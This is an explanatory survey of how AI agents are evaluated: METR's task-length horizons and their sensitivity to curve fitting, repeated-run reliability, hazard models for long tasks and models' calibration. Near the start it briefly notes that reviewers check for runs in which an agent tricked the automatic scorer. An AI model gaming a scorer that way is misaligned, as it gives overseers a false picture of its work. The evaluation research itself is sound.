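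METR first times skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks under roughly the same conditions as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. The participants have no background in the project, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. METR had too few valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used for most of 2026, so it used an expert's estimate for each of those tasks.

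Agents then attempt each task several times, typically six to eight. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scorer. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter logistic formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the slope belongs to the model and not to the question. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

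p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a 50% success rate the bracket equals 1 and the horizon is h. For 80% the bracket is 1/4. Taking h as 12 hours and β as 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, gives:

| Success rate | Length of task in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

The last row is calculated from the formula, not measured. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The table does show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what a user can safely leave to an agent.

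A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on each task of that length. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models, as Luettgau and colleagues had on GAIA. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas independent runs with the fitted probabilities would have agreed in only about 60% of cases.

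The horizon does not measure how long an agent works either, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A set of 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because people could divide them up and solve them separately. METR wants long tasks whose steps depend on each other, such as repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault.

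### From minutes to a working week

METR reported in its announcement of the original paper that the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. Agents seemed to have more trouble carrying out a sequence of actions than with the individual steps, which would fit a roughly constant risk of failure per unit of work. METR also found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4, from 2023, has an estimated horizon of four minutes. By early 2026 the leader was Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, and its successor Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours.

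These models were approaching the limit of the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) pointed out that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had already enlarged its suite in January 2026, which reduced the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the new suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and according to METR's release notes (2026), people had been timed on only five of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

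METR's current figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3 times a year when the doubling time is seven months.

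Models did worse on the update's more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore describes success on tasks with clear instructions and a checkable result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much shorter horizons in companies' data on their own work.

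### How much the exact horizon depends on the analysis

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) examined METR's calculations after the organisation had found a mistake in them. The fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made the slopes too shallow and inflated some recent 50% horizons. Removing the penalty lowered these horizons by up to 20%.

The logistic curve can cause a similar problem. It gives very short tasks a success probability close to 100%, but agents occasionally fail even on these. A steep curve makes such failures extremely improbable, so the fitted curve is shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled,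 to over two hours.

Some choices affect Opus 4.6 even more:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Standard fit, with a correction for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Standard fit, private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

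Barry compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and using each method to predict the results on that family. The shared slope gave the best predictions, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than accuracy.

The drop on private tasks is harder to interpret. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, so a model might have seen them in training. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the machine learning problems behind most of the difference. The model also does well on similar problems elsewhere. Barry's explanation is that a handful of tasks can change the result a lot. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%.

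Errors in the human times add further uncertainty. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks probably rank among the longest because their recorded times are too high, which would inflate the horizons of models whose horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

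To judge the size of this effect, Barry added further random errors to the human times and measured how the horizon changed as the errors grew. Extending that relationship backwards gives an estimate of the horizon with no errors. Under the standard curve, this correction lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by roughly 25–40%. The method extrapolates beyond the data, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A simpler check, capping every task length at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%.

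Even so, the choice of tasks affects the estimate more than the choice of curve does. Nearly all of these results stay within METR's original 95% interval, which comes from repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and runs, and often runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

The 80% horizon is particularly weak because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and cannot fit the top and bottom of the data separately. Kwa (2026) explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that improving on long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon. Suppose extra successes on long tasks raise h from two hours to four and reduce the slope from 1 to 0.6. The 80% horizon then falls from 30 minutes to 24, even though the model is no worse at any task. In Barry's comparison, other reasonable curves raised recent 80% horizons by up to 100%.

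### A plateau between two and thirty minutes

METR's curve implies that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, which can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others but never falls:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, and all models share β and f. In a more detailed version, each task also has its own difficulty, which can differ from what its human time predicts. These differences tend to be in the same direction for tasks in the same family.

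The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for models on average, even though some take people many times longer than others.

On a plateau, a small gain in ability produces a large change in the horizon. For example, if a model succeeds on 52% of three-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks, with a gradual decline in between, its 50% horizon is about ten minutes. Raising its success rate by two points on every task would lengthen the horizon to 30 minutes, and lowering it by two points would shorten the horizon to three minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase.

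Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on families of tasks left out of the fit. Both versions did better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods gave almost the same curves for the strongest models, so the plateau changes the older part of the chart more than the most recent part.

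The plateau also has little effect on how well METR's numbers measure ability. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of α and compared them with METR's horizons, the two agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 on a logarithmic scale. METR's straight-line method averages over a model's results on the whole suite, and the plateau covers only part of it. The horizons may be better estimates of a model's overall ability on these tasks than of the exact task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

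The relation between human time and difficulty could change again on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that f might have another plateau or a steep section beyond the range they studied, which ends at about 30 hours. A straight-line fit could not detect either. Human time may also be a poor predictor of success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found only a weak relation for video-understanding tasks and for a broad set of tasks from the wider economy.

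### Why the trend is more certain than the horizons

An error that changes all human times by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If every recorded time were half the true one, horizons of one, two and four hours would really be two, four and eight hours, which still double at the same pace.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

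Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR's average includes only the people who finished, and they were probably faster than the ones who failed would have been. A 12-hour horizon would rise to 15–18 hours with this correction, but fall to 7–9 hours with Barry's correction for noise. Nobody has yet combined the two in one analysis, so even the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

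The doubling time would change if the errors grew or shrank with task length. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Its times for long tasks would then be too short compared with its times for short ones, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

A more basic objection is that the method itself produces the exponential trend. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argues that once the analyst has chosen a logistic curve in log time, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the line. The argument has some merit, because if tasks are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, a steady gain in tasks solved looks like exponential growth in hours. With ten tasks for every doubling of human time, for example, models that solve ten more tasks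 every few months will double their horizon every few months.

But the formula does not make models solve more tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates are not used in the fit. If successive models had stalled, the chart would have shown it. METR also compared growth curves for the years up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The growth in horizons on these tasks is therefore a finding about the models, even though its exponential shape depends partly on using human time as the unit.

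Extending the line into the future is much riskier. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves that matched the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Even if growth stays exponential, the forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from a horizon of one 40-hour working week, a doubling time of seven months gives a horizon of about three working weeks after a year, while a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about ten.

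### Does an ability scale need equal units?

One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature at 5 degrees as at 30. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in capability, or the reverse. Lewis concludes that without equal units, there is no basis for saying that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down.

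Item response theory does not solve this problem, because no set of test results can show which ability scale has the right units. Suppose three models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, so the two steps between them are equal. If we replace each ability θ with e^θ and each difficulty b with e^b, the abilities become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the second step is 2.7 times as large as the first. With a slope of 1, the success probability is now the new ability divided by the sum of the new ability and the new difficulty, which gives exactly the same predictions as before. On a question whose original difficulty was 0, the three models still have a 50%, 73% and 88% chance of answering correctly.

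Human time has equal units, but they are units of human work. Whether going from one hour to two is as large an advance as going from ten to twenty depends on what we want to measure. The plateau shows that equal ratios of human time can correspond to very different gains in success.

The choice of scale matters for claims about acceleration. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's AECI benchmark have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If models' ability rises by one unit a year on the θ scale, progress is steady on that scale but accelerates on the e^θ scale. A gradual speed-up may therefore result from the choice of scale.

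A sudden acceleration is harder to dismiss as a product of the chosen scale. If progress becomes 1.9 times as fast on a particular day, any smooth change of scale multiplies the rates just before and just after that day by the same factor, so the ratio remains 1.9. Actual estimates compare many months on either side, and the factor can vary over those months, so they are only partly protected from the choice of scale.

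Many uses of an ability scale do not require equal units. Any rescaling that preserves order leaves the ranking of models and their predicted success probabilities unchanged. A company needs only these to judge which model is more likely to complete a certain task, as does a safety team judging whether a new model can probably do something dangerous that its predecessor could not.

When models have different slopes, their curves can cross, so which model ranks higher can depend on the length of the task. For example, one model might have a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, and another a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. The second is more likely to succeed on a two-hour task (60% to 50%), but the first is more likely to succeed on a ten-minute task (92% to 87%).

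## Does success hold up over repeated, reworded and longer tasks?

An agent that completes a task once may fail when it repeats the task, when a user words the request differently, or when the task is longer. An average success rate does not show whether this will happen, so testers run the same task many times, change its wording or conditions, and compare short tasks with long ones.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

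Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For independent attempts at a task with success probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The figure for a whole test is the average over its tasks. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on 75% of tasks and 0.8 on the other 25%, so its average success rate is 35%. With five attempts per task, the results differ greatly from those of an agent with a 35% chance on every task:

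| | Mixed tasks | Every task at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| All five succeed (pass^5) | 0.75 × 0.2⁵ + 0.25 × 0.8⁵ = 8.2% | 0.35⁵ = 0.5% |
| At least one succeeds (pass@5) | 0.75 × (1 − 0.8⁵) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.2⁵) = 75.4% | 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88.4% |

When tasks differ in difficulty, successes concentrate on the easy ones. Repeated attempts at a task then all succeed more often than they would if every task had the average success rate, and retries solve fewer of the hard tasks. For two attempts, pass^2 exceeds the square of the average success rate by exactly the variance between tasks, τ². Here pass^2 is 0.19 and the square of the average is 0.1225, so τ² is 0.0675. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, pass@k and pass^k would both equal its average success rate.

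Testers have to estimate these figures from n runs with c successes. Raising the observed rate c/n to the power k gives too high an answer on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result more than an unlucky set lowers it. If p is 0.5, for example, the true pass^5 is 3.1%, but this method gives an average of 6.7% with ten runs. The unbiased estimators count groups of k different runs instead:

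estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. If a model succeeds in eight of ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Only two runs failed, so every group of five includes a success and the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. Testers should calculate these estimates for each task and then average them across tasks, since applying the formula to pooled runs would hide the differences between tasks.

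Measuring whether success holds up requires repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) used ten runs on each of 500 tasks. It criticises the common practice of reporting only pass@1, often from a single run.

### Business tasks attempted twenty times

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 language models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding an order or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. Their software resets the simulated company's databases before every attempt and checks them afterwards, so a model fails if it misses a required change or makes an extra one.

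| Model | One attempt succeeds | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Opus 5 had had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on only about 0.03% of them. It did so on nearly half, so its failures were concentrated on the others. Qwen's average was only 15 points lower, but it was far less consistent. It succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks and every time on 10.9%, so its results were mixed on 78%. By contrast, results on GAIA and METR's tasks were mostly all-or-nothing, although those tests used fewer runs, which makes such results more likely.

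A high pass@k is useful when somebody can recognise a good attempt, as programmers can by running tests on their code. It is less useful for processing refunds. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after valid actions, so no error message would have prompted a retry. In a real company, any changes made by the first attempt would also still be in place when the second began.

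Training can raise average success without making many more tasks solvable. In Milletarì and Kundu's test of Qwen3.8-27B, further training on such tasks clearly raised pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt. The gain was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, and it had almost vanished at pass@20. The training had mostly made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

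### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" more broadly than the engineering definition. They drew on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to choose four dimensions and twelve measures:

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
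| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and tool names |
| | Wording | The same ratio for paraphrased instructions |
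| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | Severity of the violations that occur |

They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to 2026 releases such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. They used the tasks in GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

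Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. It is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. Using only five runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of zero but would score 0.2 on average. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent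 as larger ones.

Most models handled tool faults and changes to data formats well, even though each tool call had a 20% chance of failing. They had more trouble with paraphrases, for which GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction. Most recent models handled these well on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a customer-service agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start an entirely different web search.

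After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration had improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but every model was still overconfident on τ-bench. Even a well-calibrated agent's ratings may not separate its successes from its failures. An agent that reports 70% on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which results to check. For most models on τ-bench, keeping only the most confident results worked no better than keeping a random selection.

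Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare. GPT-4o judged the violations, so its mistakes affect these results.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that testing one agent design on each of two benchmarks covers little of what agents do. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may overstate the consistency of agents that need a higher setting to work well. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, one task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points.

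A more fundamental objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable, so there is no need to measure reliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only near perfect accuracy, which current agents have not reached on realistic tasks. Their consistency formula supports this, since an agent that averages 99% must have a true consistency of at least 0.96, while one that averages 70% can have any value from 0.16 to 1. At 1, the agent always fails on the same tasks, which a user can learn to avoid. Even 99% accuracy does not show how the agent handles other wordings or how much damage its failures cause.

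### Does a new wording really change the results?

A drop in accuracy after rewording may be due to chance. The wording score in the table is also capped at 1, so even an agent unaffected by rewording will score slightly below 1 on average.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 runs with the original wording and 11 of 20 with a new one. A permutation test pools the 40 results, splits them at random into two groups of 20 many times, and counts how often the groups differ by at least five successes. This happens in about 18% of splits, so the 25-point drop is weak evidence that the wording matters. If the success rates were the same with 80 runs per wording, only about 0.1% of splits would produce a gap this large.

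For answers in free text, the tester needs to measure how much two answers differ in meaning. Software can convert each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to answers with similar meanings. The tester then checks whether answers to different wordings differ more than answers to the same wording do, again by comparing the real grouping with random ones. Rauba and colleagues proposed a test of this kind for language models in 2025. A significant difference may still be harmless, for example if the new wording only makes the answers more polite.

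With many tasks, testers can compare the two wordings task by task. If the wording makes no difference, each task's change in success rate is equally likely to be up or down. A sign-flip test repeatedly reverses the signs of randomly chosen changes and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one.

An average can still miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a new wording raises success from 50% to 90% on half of the tasks and lowers it from 90% to 50% on the rest. Accuracy stays at 70%, and the agent gets a perfect wording score. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives an estimator that avoids this:

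average squared change = average of (pass^2 for wording A + pass^2 for wording B − 2 × success rate for A × success rate for B)

The formula uses the unbiased estimate of pass^2 for each task. In the example, it gives 0.16, which corresponds to a typical change of 40 points.

These tests matter because reported wording effects vary widely in size. The 76-point gap that Sclar and colleagues found for LLaMA-2-13B is far too large to be chance. In one of Ruiqi Zhao's experiments, adding a redundant sentence to an arithmetic prompt raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3-8B by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level even with 800 runs per wording.

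### The constant-hazard model

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. The simplest model of this assumes that every minute of a task, measured in human working time, carries the same risk of an error that ruins the whole task. Statisticians call this risk the hazard. If the chance of getting through one minute is s, the chance of getting through t minutes is s^t. Let T be the length at which success is 50%. Then s^T = 1/2, and:

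success at length t = (1/2)^(t/T)

Setting this equal to p and solving for t gives:

t = T × ln(1/p) / ln 2

An agent should therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks that are 32% as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks that are 1.45% as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach 80% on tasks of about 3.2 hours and 99% on tasks of about nine minutes.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports data that can test the model. Ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, attempted each of 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing three times with each of two agent designs. With the simpler design, average success was 76% on tasks that take people up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

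Tasks in the longest group are at least 24 times as long as those in the shortest. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks. If the hazard, or chance of failure per unit of task length, were the same throughout every task, it would succeed on at most 0.929²⁴, or 17%, of the longest. It succeeded on 79.8%. The other nine models also did far better than a constant hazard would predict.

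Khanal and colleagues conclude the opposite, that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts. But their calculation treats the second group of tasks as only twice as long as the first, and the third as four times as long. Those ratios might be more accurate for the number of steps an agent takes. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length need 15 to 25. Human time is therefore a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail on the document tasks. On a score that gives partial credit, models fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software as tasks got longer, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on documents.

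Performance on short tasks also did not reliably predict which model would do better on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B both succeeded on about 75% of the shortest tasks, but on the longest, Qwen3 succeeded on 34% and Llama on 55%.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who had proposed the constant-hazard model for agents in 2025, revised his view the next year. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a shape parameter κ:

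success at length t = (1/2)^((t/T)^κ)

The hazard is constant if κ is 1 and falls during the task if κ is less than 1. Hamilton's estimates for METR's data were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. With a 50% horizon of ten hours, the shape makes a large difference:

| Success rate | Length with constant hazard | Length with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
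| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 25% | 20 hours | 32 hours |

METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as this model, but Ord says it can give a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

The hazard, or risk of failure per unit of time, can appear to fall across a set of tasks even when it is constant within each one. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard with a 50% horizon of one hour, and the other half have one of 16 hours. Going from tasks of zero length to one-hour tasks lowers average success by 27%. Going from eight hours to nine lowers it by only about 4%, because agents already fail nearly all of the harder tasks at those lengths.

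Repeated runs can help distinguish these explanations. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind, since both require two hours without a fatal error. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. By the same reasoning, the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Ruiqi Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the ordinary horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times the four-run length, which would fit a rising hazard.

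Ruiqi Zhao's own analysis found no clear case of a falling hazard. When it compared only runs from different batches, it pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older suite and for three of the five it could cover in the newer one. This finding is fragile, because none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise on the newer tasks that people had been timed on.

### Long tasks can be harder from the start

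All these interpretations assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Ruiqi Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 chains eight times in a 24-step version and eight times in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but 573 of 800 long runs. By the sign-flip test, chance would produce such a gap less than 0.01% of the time.

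The same effect appeared in three further experiments with new chains, including one with gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B lost 11.5 points when the lists covered 48 steps but the prompt still asked for only 24 results, although the longer lists added just 144 tokens. Neither model was acting as an agent, and arithmetic chains are a very artificial task, so the effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary work.

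Khanal and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents. GLM-4.5 Air ended its run before finishing the first part of the job in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. They attribute this to mistakes that lead to further mistakes. But failures this early leave little time for mistakes to build up, so an explanation at least as good is that the longer tasks are harder from the start.

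### Recovery and dependent errors

The constant-hazard model also assumes that agents cannot repair their mistakes. Suppose that at each step, correct work has a 5% chance of going wrong and incorrect work has a 20% chance of being fixed. Over many steps, the chance that the work is correct settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, and stays there as the task gets longer. If the chance of repair were only 5%, the chance that the work is correct would settle at 50%. Without repairs, it would fall to 8% after 50 steps.

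Dependence between errors can raise or lower an agent's success rate on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step fails 10% of the time, and any failed step makes the whole run fail. If the failures are independent, the agent completes 35% of its runs. If they all occur in the same runs, it completes 90%. Khanal and colleagues argue that dependent errors hurt performance on long tasks, but this is true only if one mistake makes later ones more likely or harder to repair.

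They also tried to detect agents that had lost their way, by looking for disorganised use of tools. Two of the best models on long tasks, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, were flagged most often, on 19% and 13% of the longest tasks. An agent must use at least four different tools in a short window of calls to be flagged, so the method can flag sensible exploration and miss an agent that keeps repeating the same call. The study's other agent design, which added a scratchpad for notes, did not improve any model's results on the longer tasks.

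Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones. They estimate that DeepSeek V3, which succeeds on 79.8% of the long tasks, would complete each short piece 92.9% of the time. At that rate, it would complete five independent pieces in a row only 69% of the time. If somebody checked each piece and the agent could retry a failed one once from a clean start, with the same chance of success, it would complete all five about 97% of the time. In Ruiqi Zhao's arithmetic experiment, giving the model the correct result of step 24 and setting the remaining steps as a new task brought its error rate back down to that of a short task.

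## Can a model's confidence bound its errors?

If an agent fails one task in five, its user wants to know which results to check. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model how confident it is in each one. The usefulness of these estimates depends on their calibration (whether stated confidence matches the success rate) and discrimination (whether confidence is higher for correct results than for incorrect ones).

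### Three models that are right 70% of the time

Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 700 right. Model A's stated confidence is 70% on every question. Model B's is 90% on 750 questions, of which it gets 675 right, and 10% on the other 250, of which it gets 25 right. Model C gives the same answers as B, but its stated confidence is 99% where B's is 90%, and 80% where B's is 10%.

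| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B | 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| C | 99% or 80% | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

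Model C's confidence scores are far too high, but they identify the doubtful answers as well as B's do. Anyone with a record of C's past results can correct the scores by reading "99%" as 90% and "80%" as 10%. Relabelling doesn't help with A, because A gives every answer the same confidence.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is:

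q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The expected score is smallest when p equals q, so a model cannot improve it by overstating or understating its confidence. The score depends on both calibration and how predictable the outcomes are, which is why A and C get similar scores for opposite reasons.

### How well models predict their own failures

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

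Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always giving 25% confidence. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence is well calibrated, but it also does worse than this baseline, scoring 0.25. A poor Brier score on this test therefore doesn't always indicate poor calibration.

Newer models still differ widely in calibration. In the question-answering tests of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Nearly all its ratings were above 90%, so they did little to distinguish doubtful answers from the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

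Overconfidence is much greater on very hard problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometry that the model gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average forecast for the 87 that were still open and clearly stated was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). The forecasts still had some value for choosing problems, since the model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. The forecasts' AUROC was 0.71, but with only nine successes the standard error is about 0.1.

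Coding agents discriminate less well. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models judge finished solutions to 100 difficult software tasks, each written by an agent built on the same model:

| Model | Average forecast | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
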